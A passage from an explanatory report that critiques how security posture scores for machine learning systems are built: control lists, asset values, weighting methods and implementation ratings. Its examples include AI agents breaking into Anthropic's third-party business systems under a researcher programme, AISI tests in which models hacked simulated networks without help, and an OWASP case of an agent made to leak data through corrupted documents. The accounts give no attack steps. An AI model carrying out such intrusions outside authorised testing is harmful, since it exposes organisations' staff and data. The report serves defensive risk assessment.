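An intrusion at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows why a list of only AI-specific controls may be too narrow. Cathedral, a security start-up, used AI agents to look for weaknesses under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers, and disclosed the results in October 2026. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through third-party software for sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models.

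Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of business systems, but said that customer conversations, source code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were never exposed. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the outside tools. If so, a high score for that software could have been accurate but given a director little idea of where the company was exposed.

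The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral followed the programme's rules. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the draft report, considered the findings significant. In 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), he says connected third-party applications are a difficult problem for companies everywhere, but one that Anthropic could have handled better.

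The 2020 list does fairly well here, because it includes supply chain security, access control and network monitoring. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. But the list has a single supply chain factor to cover every supplier, from the source of a pre-trained model to the vendor of the payroll system. An assessor thinking about machine learning might overlook the payroll vendor and rate only the model's source.

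Asset selection creates another gap. Breier and colleagues have organisations list the assets that their use of machine learning affects, and a salary database probably isn't one of them. If an organisation listed only the model weights, the calculation would leave out the salary records, and a high protection score would be consistent with what happened, since Anthropic says nobody reached the weights.

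The OWASP standard's preface presents it as an addition to existing standards, and a company could use it for the AI layer and ISO 27001 for the rest. But it would be a mistake to present a score from the narrower OWASP list as the security posture of the whole organisation.

### Adding a fourth factor

Adding a factor can lower the score, just as removing one raised it in the worked example. Suppose the organisation has now fully implemented the load balancer, the data store and robust training, so all three have an implementation score of 1. Every asset then has a protection score of 1.00 for proactive confidentiality, and total coverage is also 1.00.

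Then someone points out that asset 4 is a model anyone can query without limit, and that a competitor could copy it. The organisation adds query limits to the list as a fourth factor, with a base weight of 4 for proactive confidentiality and a mapping strength of 5 for asset 4. It has not put the limits in place, so the implementation score is 0.

Until now only the data store protected asset 4's confidentiality, with a product of 2 × 1 = 2. The new factor's product is 4 × 5 = 20, which raises the sum to 22 and lowers the protection score from 1.00 to 2/22 = 0.09. Asset 4 accounts for 45% of the total value, so total coverage drops to 0.59.

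| Query limits | Protection score of asset 4 | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Not on the list | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| On the list, absent | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| On the list, half finished | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| On the list, finished | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The defences are the same in the first two rows. If the organisation then half implements query limits, it scores 0.79, while an otherwise identical competitor that never considered them still scores 1.00 despite weaker protection. A manager whose bonus depended on the score would therefore have a good reason not to point out missing controls.

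The size of the drop depends on what the list already contains. If the query limits protected asset 1 instead, with the same ratings, total coverage would fall only to 0.88, because asset 1 is worth less and the other factors already give it a sum of 24 instead of 2.

If the list is short, the score changes sharply whenever somebody notices a gap. A missing control can have almost no effect on the score when the list is long. With equal weights, lacking one of the matrix's 247 controls lowers the score by 0.4 of a percentage point, even if that control would have stopped the attack, so a serious gap can look trivial.

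### Documented exclusions and known attacks

Breier and colleagues require documented reasons for removing a factor, but this only partly solves the problem, because nobody has to explain why a control was never on the list. The tailoring step describes removing factors and does not mention adding them, so a bank with an unprotected assistant could follow it exactly without having to document anything about prompt injection.

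NIST is more permissive, letting organisations borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions as apply" from its overlays. That is reasonable for guidance, which ought to fit each user, but it is a poor basis for comparing scores because two organisations that borrowed different suggestions would be dividing by different totals.

One remedy would be to publish two scores, one that leaves out the excluded factors and one that counts them as absent. In the example these would be 1.00 and 0.59, and a reader could see how much the score depended on the exclusion. Some exclusions are plainly right, so the lower score would not always be fairer. Neither score would account for controls that nobody has thought of.

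Another approach is to derive the list from attacks. Kressel and colleagues start with ATLAS, a public collection of techniques against AI systems that MITRE compiles from real attacks and demonstrations. For each threat or concern, they identify NIST controls that address it. This shows which known techniques have no control against them. The bank's reviewer could find prompt injection among the techniques and ask what the bank does about it, whether or not the bank wanted to raise it.

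Such a list is only as complete as the collection of attacks it is based on. Kressel and colleagues concede that "Not every adversarial action is knowable or controllable", and they note that accidents can have similar consequences. Breier and colleagues argue that broader risk management can limit the damage from attacks nobody expected. Backups and incident response help against many attacks that are not in any collection. A list of known techniques is probably better used to check a general list than to replace it.

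### Counting one thing several times

Overlapping factors can raise a score without adding protection. The 2020 list includes data governance, model governance, cybersecurity roles and responsibilities, and accountability. The descriptions of the two governance factors are nearly identical. Full marks require trained staff with clearly defined responsibilities for handling and securing the data for one factor and the model for the other. In both, a lack of accountability is the worst case, although accountability is also a separate factor. A bank that wrote one good document assigning these responsibilities could gain marks on all four.

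With equal weights, those four factors would make up 13% of the score and model robustness 3%. The real shares are unknown because the base weights are not published, but the formulas do not correct for overlap.

In the three-factor example, if the data store is finished and robust training is absent, the proactive confidentiality of asset 1 is 4/24 = 0.17. Listing the data store twice, once as "storage" and once as "accountability", with the same weights and ratings, raises the score to 8/28 = 0.29 without adding any protection. If the data store were missing and robust training were finished, listing the data store twice would lower the score.

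Two similar factors can still measure different things. For example, a bank may have had careful rules for customer data for decades but have no one in charge of its models, and separate governance factors for data and models would let an assessor see that. An assessor can test for overlap by asking whether one factor could realistically be in place without the other. If not, the simplest fix is to merge them. The assessor can also split the original base weight between them. In the example, giving the two entries a base weight of 1 each, instead of 2, brings the score back to 0.17.

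Even without duplicates, a topic split into more controls implicitly gets more weight. Five of the ten general security factors concern reporting, handling, investigating and learning from incidents, while only one factor covers training models to resist attack. Catalogues also differ widely in how they divide the same topic. In Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, a mapping of an earlier version of the matrix, one NIST control for managing user accounts corresponds to 11 controls in the matrix. An organisation with excellent account management would get one mark for it with NIST's controls and as many as 11 with the Alliance's, unless someone adjusted the weights.

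## Valuing assets for confidentiality, integrity and availability

Listing assets involves the same decisions as listing controls: what to include, how finely to divide the list and how much each entry should count. In Breier and colleagues' method, how much an asset counts depends on the value the assessor gives it, from 1 to 100.

### Fifteen assets behind one model

Breier and colleagues leave each organisation to draw up its own asset inventory, but Bitton and colleagues provide one for a typical production system. It lists 15 assets, which fall into roughly four groups.

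| Group | Assets |
|---|---|
| Storage (4) | Data lake, feature store, model file, model repository |
| Preparation and training (5) | Data extraction, data preparation, data labelling, feature selection, model training |
| Checks (5) | Data validation, offline evaluation, offline validation, online validation, performance monitoring |
| Use (1) | Model serving |

At the bank, the data lake would hold raw transactions, and the feature store would hold quantities computed from them, such as a card's average daily spending. Offline evaluation measures a new version's accuracy, offline validation checks that it beats a minimum standard, and online validation compares it with the current version on live traffic.

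A bank that asked only its data scientists for an inventory would probably miss some of the 15 assets. Bitton and colleagues explain that researchers mostly work with a fixed dataset on one computer and hand over a trained model and a report. Six of the assets don't exist at that stage: data validation, the feature store, the model repository, online validation, model serving and performance monitoring.

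Many of the 15 assets are components that matter because of what depends on them. The feature selection program may have cost little to write, but its value should reflect the damage from tampering, which could weaken every later version of the detector.

Breier and colleagues give no rule for turning damage into a number from 1 to 100, but they list costs to consider, including repairs, lost revenue, departing customers and lawsuits. They also mention that European data protection law allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, though they leave legal penalties out of their model. The bank could include these penalties in the value of its customer records.

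The scale also limits how far apart two values can be. Suppose a leak of the customer records would cost £30 million and tampering with a minor script would cost £30,000. The ratio is 1,000 to 1, but the scale allows at most 100 to 1. A hundred such scripts would therefore count as much as the customer records, although the damage from all of them would be only a tenth as large.

### One value for all three attributes

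A bigger weakness is that the formula uses a single value for each asset across confidentiality, integrity and availability. Suppose the bank lists two assets, its transaction history and its fraud detector, and values them equally. The confidentiality protection score is 0.2 for the history and 0.9 for the detector. Total coverage for confidentiality is (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.55.

But a leak of the history would expose every customer's spending, while a leak of the detector would mainly help fraudsters. If the history holds 90% of the confidentiality value, coverage is (0.9 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.27, about half the original figure. Equal values may still fairly reflect the two assets' overall importance, since the bank needs the detector running all day and could manage for a while without the history.

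The error can also make an organisation look worse than it is. If the detector has an availability protection score of 0.8 and the history has 0.3, valuing them equally again gives a coverage of 0.55, but assigning 90% of the availability value to the detector would give 0.75.

Changing the mapping strengths can't correct this. If the assessor halved every mapping strength for the detector to show that its secrecy matters less, the halving would cancel out in Equation 1, and the detector would keep its score of 0.9.

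One remedy is to give each asset separate values for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and calculate its share for each attribute. An organisation with 20 assets would then need 60 values instead of 20, a small addition to the 620 mapping strengths it already has to supply. It would still have to weight the attributes before adding the results together. Otherwise, a bank that could lose ten times as much from leaks as from outages would give confidentiality and availability the same weight.

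### Low, moderate or high

The US government has rated confidentiality, integrity and availability separately since 2004, under FIPS 199. Agencies following this standard, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (Ross and Swanson, 2004), rate the potential impact of losing each attribute as low, moderate or high. NIST defines low impact as a limited adverse effect on the organisation's operations, its assets or individuals, moderate as a serious effect, and high as a severe or catastrophic one.

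Every federal agency must rate its information for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and so must contractors that run federal systems, according to Knox Systems' *FIPS 199*, a vendor's guide. In one of its examples, investigative information rates high for confidentiality and moderate for the other two. NIST publishes suggested levels for common types of information. Breier and colleagues provide no such reference values, so two banks could easily score the same asset differently, one at 60 and the other at 90.

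Most systems hold several types of information. For each attribute, the standard gives the system the highest level that any of its information has. *Selecting Security Control Baselines*, part of NIST's control catalogue, explains this rule, which is called the high-water mark. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the highest of the three results becomes the system's overall level, which determines the minimum security requirements. With invented ratings, the bank's system might look like this.

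| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction history | High | Moderate | Low |
| Fraud-scoring service | Low | Moderate | High |
| Marketing statistics | Low | Low | Low |
| Whole system | High | Moderate | High |

The overall level is high.

An advantage of the high-water mark over an average is that harmless assets cannot offset a dangerous one. If low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the average confidentiality rating in the table is 1.67, which is below moderate, even though a leak of the transaction history could be catastrophic. Adding 20 more harmless datasets would lower the average to 1.09 but leave the high-water mark unchanged. The high-water mark also depends only on the order of the levels. Averaging counts the step from low to moderate as equal to the step from moderate to high, which nothing in the definitions supports.

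A single overall rating loses detail. Of the 27 ways to rate three attributes on three levels, one comes out as low overall, seven as moderate and 19 as high. Clayton State University's *FIPS 199*, a summary for its staff, includes a system that is high only for availability and another that is high only for confidentiality, and both are rated high overall. An agency would begin with the controls for a high-impact system in either case, and could spend a lot of money on secrecy for information that is already public.

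Agencies can recover some of the detail lost in a single overall level. *RA-2 Security Categorization*, an entry in NIST's catalogue, has an optional step that ranks systems more finely within each level. NIST's *Categorize Step*, a guide to the procedure, has agencies document a system's three ratings separately from its overall level, so anyone who needs the ratings can look them up.

Those three ratings would be a better starting point for a posture score than a single value, but the formula needs numbers, and the result depends on which numbers are chosen. In the two-asset example, suppose the history rates high for confidentiality and the detector rates low. Coverage is 0.38 if high counts as 3 and low as 1, but 0.21 if high counts as 100 and low is still 1.

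### Requirements in vulnerability scores

Scores for individual software flaws have long allowed for differences in what organisations need to protect. The best known is CVSS, which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) separates a flaw's fixed qualities, which make up its base score, from "environmental" factors that depend on the organisation. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), these factors include separate requirements for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The bank could set a high confidentiality requirement for the server holding its transaction history and a low one for a server holding published interest rates, and the same flaw would be rated more severe on the first server.

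The bank has to value its assets itself. The NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, publishes ratings only for a vulnerability's fixed qualities, although it offers a calculator for the rest. An organisation that copies published scores into its own assessment leaves out the value of its assets.

OWASP has been adapting this approach to AI, but its current version no longer has the separate requirements. An early draft of its *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* rated them at 0.5 for low, 1 for medium and 1.5 for high, and added a fourth requirement for societal impact. Version 0.8, which OWASP (2026) released in March, starts with the CVSS base score and adds an "agentic uplift" for features such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory. It then reduces the total by up to a third if the organisation has strong defences.

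In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee corrupts the documents that a public relations agent relies on, and the agent leaks internal information. The flaw has a base score of 5.8. The agent scores 7.5 out of 10 for risky features, and a factor of 0.97 reflects that a method of attack is known. The result is 5.8 + (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 8.9. Two companies with the same technical ratings would both get 8.9, even if one had far more to lose from the leak. OWASP asks business owners for information to support "Environmental Metrics", but its equation has no term for them.

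### Recording one asset as three

Scores also depend on how finely the assessor divides the inventory. In the original three-factor example, the four assets had proactive confidentiality scores of 0.08, 0.50, 0.17 and 0.50, with an unweighted mean of 0.31.

Suppose asset 2 is a customer database with copies in three regions, and another assessor lists each copy as a separate asset. The same controls protect every copy, so each scores 0.50. The mean over the six assets is then 0.38, although the organisation is as secure as before. Splitting asset 1 into three instead would lower the mean to 0.24.

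Total coverage is safer, as long as the assessor divides the value as well as the asset. If the three copies share asset 2's value of 10, coverage remains 0.32. If each copy gets 10, perhaps because the assessor rates each one separately, coverage rises to 0.34. The change is small only because asset 2 has so little of the total value.

Bitton and colleagues' inventory has the same problem. Five of its 15 assets are checks, so in an unweighted mean the checks would make up a third of the score and the model file a fifteenth. Another assessor could reasonably record the five checks as one asset, "testing and monitoring", which would reduce their share to an eleventh.

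A sensible rule is to split an asset only when its parts differ in value or protection. A test copy of the database that every developer can read should have its own entry, because the main database's score would not reflect how exposed the copy is. Duplicate entries do not affect the high-water mark, because listing a high-impact asset three times does not raise the highest rating.

### When one asset supports many others

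Breier and colleagues provide no way to record that one asset depends on another. Bitton and colleagues point out that a feature store lets an organisation reuse features for different machine learning tasks. This reuse means that one corrupted feature could affect several models.

The same applies to a model that serves several tasks. Suppose the bank uses one model to screen card payments, online transfers and new account applications, and values each task at 30. The integrity protection score is 0.2 for the model and 0.8 for each task. The result depends heavily on how the assessor treats the model.

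| How the assessor values the model | Model | Tasks | Integrity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At its replacement cost | 10 | 90 | 0.74 |
| At the value of the tasks that rely on it | 90 | 90 | 0.50 |
| At the value of those tasks, which the assessor removes to avoid double counting | 90 | 0 | 0.20 |

If a corrupted model would ruin all three tasks, 0.20 is the most realistic figure, because good procedures elsewhere could not make up for bad predictions. A higher figure would be reasonable if the bank could quickly switch to hand-written rules.

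Dependence also differs between attributes, which is another reason to value them separately. A model outage would interrupt all three tasks, but copying the model would not give a thief the account applications. However, membership inference can expose the training data through the model, so the model's confidentiality value should include some of the value of that data.

OWASP's current system handles this better than it handles asset values. It relies on CVSS 4.0, which separates harm to the flawed system from harm to "subsequent" systems and rates confidentiality, integrity and availability for each. OWASP tells assessors to consider every system that a compromised agent could reach through its tools or other agents. In its example of a cascading failure, a customer-facing agent passes on a malicious message without losing confidential information or corrupting its own data, but the message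 seriously damages the integrity and availability of the agents that receive it.

### Separating exposure from importance

A weakly protected asset is not necessarily important, so *AI Native Asset Intelligence* (Engelberg, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) scores weakness and importance separately, then combines the scores. The method, developed at the security company Sola Security, ranks an organisation's servers, accounts, databases and other resources by how urgently each needs attention, with higher scores for more urgent cases. "AI native" means that language models interpret the evidence about each resource. Most of the resources themselves are ordinary cloud resources.

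The exposure score comes from faulty settings and known attack paths. The importance score, called context, combines four ratings from 0 to 1: how unusual the asset's settings are, how much else a break-in could affect, how critical its business function is and how sensitive its data is. The business rating partly reflects dependence. One of its criteria gives 0.4 to a resource that only runs its own workload, 0.7 to a shared service and 1 to a resource that controls others.

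The exposure score is multiplied by a factor based on the context figure. In the paper's example, outsiders can write files to a storage area, and each new file starts a program. The exposure score is 0.811 and the four context ratings combine to 0.73. The multiplier is 1 + 0.3 × (2 × 0.73 − 1) = 1.14, and the final score is 0.811 × 1.14 = 0.925.

With these settings, the multiplier ranges only from 0.7 to 1.3. Engelberg and colleagues limit it deliberately, so that an important asset with no known weakness does not go to the top of the list. But a trivial asset with an exposure of 0.6 then scores 0.42 and ranks above a vital one with an exposure of 0.3, which scores 0.39. A bank that stood to lose £30 million from the vital asset might well prefer to look at it first.

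The formula for context has a side effect that probably matters more. It multiplies together how far each rating falls short of 1, so a single rating of 1 produces the maximum context whatever the other ratings are. The business rating works the same way, and one of its criteria gives a 1 to anything in production use rather than development or testing. By the printed formulas, a minor production script would therefore get the same multiplier of 1.3 as the payment system. In practice, such a signal overrides everything else, much like a high-water mark, though the paper describes it as one that can "substantially increase the score".

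Engelberg and colleagues tried the method on one organisation's inventory of 131,625 resources, of which 39,304 had at least one sign of weakness and only eight had a known attack path. They examined how the scores responded to different settings, but did not compare the ranking with experts' judgements or real incidents. The size of the inventory shows why they automated the work, since the 2020 framework would require somebody to supply more than four million mapping strengths.

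Their context figure is still a single number for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A public website that must stay online and a private archive that must stay secret could therefore get the same multiplier, even if the only weakness in each was a setting that let outsiders read its files.

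## Setting the weights of controls

In Breier and colleagues' framework, the base weights of controls run from 0 to 5 and, like asset values, depend on somebody's judgement.

### What a weight should mean

A control's weight should reflect how much protection the bank gains by taking the control from its worst level to its best, because the formula multiplies the weight by an implementation score from 0 to 1. General importance is a poor basis for a weight because it doesn't measure that gain. For example, most people who work with machine learning would probably call the quality of labels very important, since a fraud detector learns what fraud is from them, but the weight should still depend on how much protection better labels would add.

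In the 2020 framework, the worst level for labelling is using a third party's labels without checking any of them, and the best is checking all of them. If the third party gets nearly every label right, checking adds little, however much the detector depends on the labels.

Decision analysts call this approach swing weighting. The assessor imagines an organisation with every control at its worst level and picks the one that would do the most good if it moved to its best level. That control gets 100 points, and the assessor rates the others against it. If access control comes first and label checking would do half as much good, label checking gets 50. These scores become 5 and 2.5 on the framework's scale, but the scale is supposed to use only whole numbers, so the assessor would have to round the 2.5.

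An assessor can check a swing weight by proposing a trade to someone who knows the asset. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, explain that in a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights determines how much one item must rise to make up for a fall in the other. In the worked example, robust training has a relative weight of 0.83 for the proactive confidentiality of asset 1, and the data store has 0.17. The ratio is five to one, so a rise of 0.1 in robust training makes up for a fall of 0.5 in the data store. If the person who knows the asset wouldn't accept that trade, the weights are wrong.

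The five-to-one ratio in the example comes from multiplying base weights of 4 and 2 by mapping strengths of 5 and 2. The assessor never chose that ratio directly. Each pair of ratings could look reasonable alone, so it makes sense to check the ratio after multiplying.

Swing weighting also shows where a fixed weight can't work. Network monitoring is worth very little in an organisation with every control at its worst, but a lot in one with a team to respond to alarms. The assessor can choose a weight in between, but it will be too high for some organisations and too low for others.

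### Comparing controls in pairs

The 2020 paper gives base weights only for its three invented factors, so an organisation that wants to use the 31 real ones has to find 186 numbers itself. One way is to ask experts to compare two controls at a time, which people find easier than rating a long list at once. The best-known method of this kind is Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process (AHP).

Suppose an expert compares three controls by how much each would protect the integrity of the fraud detector. She judges robust training to be 3 times as effective as checking the labels and 5 times as effective as backups, and checking the labels to be 3 times as effective as backups. Each judgement also determines the reverse comparison, so backups score 1/5 against robust training.

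| | Robust training | Checked labels | Backups | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Checked labels | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| Backups | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.10 |

To get the weights, multiply the three numbers in each row and take the cube root. The results are 2.466, 1 and 0.405. Dividing each by their total of 3.871 gives 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. (The full method uses a matrix calculation called an eigenvector, which gives the same answer for three items.)

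The expert's judgements don't quite fit together. If robust training is worth 3 times as much as checked labels, and checked labels are worth 3 times as much as backups, then robust training should be worth 9 times as much as backups, but she said 5. AHP measures such conflicts with a consistency ratio:

1. Multiply each judgement in the first row by the weight of the control it refers to, and add up: (1 × 0.637) + (3 × 0.258) + (5 × 0.105) = 1.936.
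2. Divide by the weight of the row's own control: 1.936 ÷ 0.637 = 3.039. Perfectly consistent judgements would give exactly 3, the number of controls.
3. Divide the excess by the number of controls minus one: 0.039 ÷ 2 = 0.019.
4. Divide by 0.58, the average result for three items when the judgements are random: 0.019 ÷ 0.58 = 0.03.

By convention, a ratio under 0.1 is acceptable. If she had said 3 instead of 5 in the comparison with backups, the ratio would be 0.12 and she would have to reconsider her judgements.

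On the framework's scale from 0 to 5, her weights round to 5, 2 and 1, about as coarse as the 5, 3 and 1 that the US Department of Defense uses for its contractors' controls. AHP never produces a weight of zero, so the expert would first have to remove controls that contribute nothing to the attribute, such as a load balancer for confidentiality.

Pairwise comparison becomes laborious as the number of controls grows. Three controls need three comparisons, but 31 need 31 × 30 ÷ 2 = 465 for each attribute. Across all three attributes, with separate proactive and reactive weights, the total is 2,790. Breier and colleagues left pairwise comparison out to keep the method easy for the evaluator.

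That is a good reason to avoid it for mapping strengths, which every organisation has to supply for every asset, but a weaker reason to avoid it for base weights, which somebody sets once for everyone. The hierarchy in AHP also reduces the work, since experts compare only items at the same level. With the framework's four groups of 7, 7, 7 and 10 factors, they would need 108 comparisons within groups and 6 between groups, or 114 instead of 465. At a minute each, that is about two hours per attribute instead of nearly eight.

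The six comparisons between groups would be the hardest, because an expert has to judge whether seven data controls together would do more good than seven model controls. But a few experts could manage the job, and publishing even rough base weights would have made the framework much more useful.

### Eight experts rank the attacks

Bitton and colleagues used AHP to rate the severity of attacks on machine learning, a closely related problem. They divided severity into four categories: what the attacker needs to have or know, and the attack's impact, complexity and performance. Eight experts in adversarial machine learning and cybersecurity then compared pairs of attributes on a nine-level scale. For example, they judged whether it is harder for an attacker to get data similar to the training data or to tamper with what a sensor records, and by how much.

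The experts considered access to the deployed model file the hardest thing for an attacker to get. They rated tampering and leaks as more severe than denial of service. The attacker's requirements mattered most to the overall severity, well ahead of impact. The highest scores therefore went to attacks that need little more than the ability to query the model, including some kinds of evasion and model stealing.

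Poisoning attacks scored relatively low "despite their impact", which Bitton and colleagues attribute to the attacker's need to write to the training data. That seems fair for a model trained once on a well-guarded dataset. It is less convincing for one that keeps learning from its users, like the Gmail spam filter that attackers poisoned, because anyone who uses such a model can add to its training data.

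Turning these severity scores directly into base weights would also be a mistake. Writing to the training data is hard partly because organisations protect it. A swing weight starts from the worst level, which for data storage in the 2020 framework means that no security controls protect the store, and poisoning would then be much easier. A bank that gave data storage a low weight because poisoning is difficult would be neglecting a control that helps make it difficult.

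All eight experts had consistency ratios under 0.1, but anyone who exceeded this limit had to revise their answers until they met it. The ratios are therefore weak evidence of how clear the experts' first opinions were, and an expert who revises an answer to meet the limit may end up further from what they believe.

Bitton and colleagues measured agreement between the experts with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and got 0.75. They count anything above 0.6 as strong agreement. With eight experts, a W of 0.75 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.71 between two experts' rankings. But Kendall's W compares only the order of the controls. If one expert thinks robust training is worth twice as much as backups and another thinks it is worth nine times as much, they agree perfectly by this measure, yet their weights would produce quite different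 scores.

Even complete agreement would not show that the experts were right. Averaging eight opinions removes individual errors but not shared ones. People who study adversarial machine learning read much the same papers, which concentrate on attacks that criminals seldom seem to use. A panel of fraud investigators might agree just as strongly on a different ranking.

The consistency ratio compares an expert's answers with each other, and Kendall's W compares them with other experts' answers. Testing the ranking's accuracy would require comparing it with outcomes, for example by checking whether the attacks rated most severe caused the most damage, but there is little data for that. An organisation can still find out whether a disputed weight matters by varying it and seeing how much the score changes.

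### A large weight with little influence

A control with a large weight can have almost no effect on which organisation ranks first. Suppose the bank scores four possible suppliers on two controls, giving access control 60% of the weight and robust training 40%.

| Supplier | Access control (60%) | Robust training (40%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
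| C | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The final ranking of the suppliers is C, D, B, A, the same as their ranking on robust training. Supplier A comes last despite having the best access control. All four have good access control, so differences in it can change the score by at most 0.06, while differences in robust training can change it by 0.32.

Paruolo and colleagues studied this effect in published rankings of countries and universities. They measured an item's influence by how much of the variation in the final scores would disappear, on average, if every country or university had the same value for that item. In the 2009 Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of countries' health, education and income, the weights ranged from 11% for school enrolment to 33% for income, but all four items had nearly the same influence. In a British university ranking, the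 ratio of teachers to students had 20% of the weight but about 9% of the influence.

Correlation between items can have the same effect. In one of their examples, a dean gives equal weight to research, teaching and administration, and the scores for all three have the same spread. If staff who do well in teaching also tend to do well in administration, with a correlation of 0.7, teaching and administration each account for about 66% of the variation in the total and research for only 23%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because teaching and administration overlap.) The same is likely to happen with data governance, model governance and model robustness in the 2020 list. An organisation that documents responsibility for its data probably does so for its models too, so with equal weights, the two governance factors could easily have much more influence on a ranking than robustness.

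Negative correlations can make an item almost irrelevant. The Sustainable Society Index gives a weight of two sevenths to both "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world", but the first accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the scores and the second for less than a tenth.

Adjusting the weights doesn't always help. Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would give each item its stated importance in five of the indices. In four of them, at least one item would have needed a negative weight, so a country or university would have lost marks for doing well on it. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, where the two items meant to be equally important would have needed weights of 16% and 41%.

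For security scores, it is probably better to leave the weights alone and publish each control's influence next to its weight, which is one of the remedies Paruolo and colleagues suggest. Access control has little influence on the ranking of suppliers because they all do it well, and that is no reason to change its weight. If supplier C abandoned access control, its score would drop from 0.87 to 0.36 and it would come last. Weights chosen to equalise influence would also change whenever a supplier joined or left the comparison.

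None of this affects an organisation that scores only itself, because there is no ranking to influence. The weights in the formula still set the rate at which one control makes up for another.

### Fixed weights and improving attackers

Breier and colleagues want base weights to stay the same from one assessment to the next. Then, if the bank scores 0.5 one year and 0.6 the next, the rise can't come from a change in the base weights. A manager also can't improve the score by lowering the base weights of missing controls.

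A control's weight describes how well it works against attackers, and attackers change. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

By December, models could do the same to a much harder target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the April network, and its builders did not plant a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the design had been through threat modelling and a security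 review. A network like it would probably have earned good marks for several of the 2020 factors. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9 points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore can't show how much monitoring and incident response would have helped, even though those are the controls whose weights an assessor might now want to raise.

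Still, fixed weights are hard to reconcile with the pace of change. AISI also estimates the length of cybersecurity task that leading models can complete reliably, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the faster rate by almost 6. Any base weights dating from the framework's publication in December 2020 would now be six years old.

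*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the December results by telling organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The NCSC says in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

A week earlier, however, the NCSC had given a reason not to discard the old weights altogether. It reported more AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI makes the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which leaves less room for error in organisations that neglect the basics. Earlier in November, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, similarly blamed vulnerabilities that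 organisations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

If that is right, the order of the weights may stay valid for longer than their sizes. Patching has always belonged near the top. In the 2020 framework, its worst level is occasional updates with no formal process, and its best is a process that keeps systems up to date. When attackers needed weeks to exploit a new flaw, an organisation that updated occasionally might often have avoided a breach. If they need only hours, the difference in risk between the two levels is larger, and patching deserves a larger weight.

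Bitton and colleagues say that risk assessment frameworks need regular updates to cope with new attacks, and the same should apply to base weights. A yearly review seems reasonable, with an extra one after a result like December's. To keep scores comparable, the organisation can calculate the score with both the old and new weights in the year they change, much as statisticians link old and new versions of a price index.

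In the three-factor example, total coverage for proactive confidentiality was 0.32. Suppose over the next year the organisation raises the data store's implementation score from 0.5 to 0.6, and a review raises the store's base weight from 2 to 4.

| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data store at 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Data store at 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

A board that saw only the two yearly scores would think coverage had risen by 0.10. With the extra calculation, it can see that 0.06 came from better protection and 0.04 from the new weights. Whoever sets the weights should also be independent of the managers whose work the score measures, or those managers could use the review to raise the score by changing the weights.

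New weights can't reflect a general improvement in attackers, though. If better attack tools made every control on the list half as effective, halving all the base weights to match would still leave total coverage at 0.32, because the change would cancel out, as it does with mapping strengths.

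## Rating how well each control is implemented

The base weights in the 2020 framework are supposed to stay the same from year to year, so an organisation improves its score mostly by raising its implementation scores. An assessor has to decide, for example, whether the bank's backups deserve 0.5 or 0.9, and a director has to trust that another assessor would have given a similar score.

### Three, four or five levels

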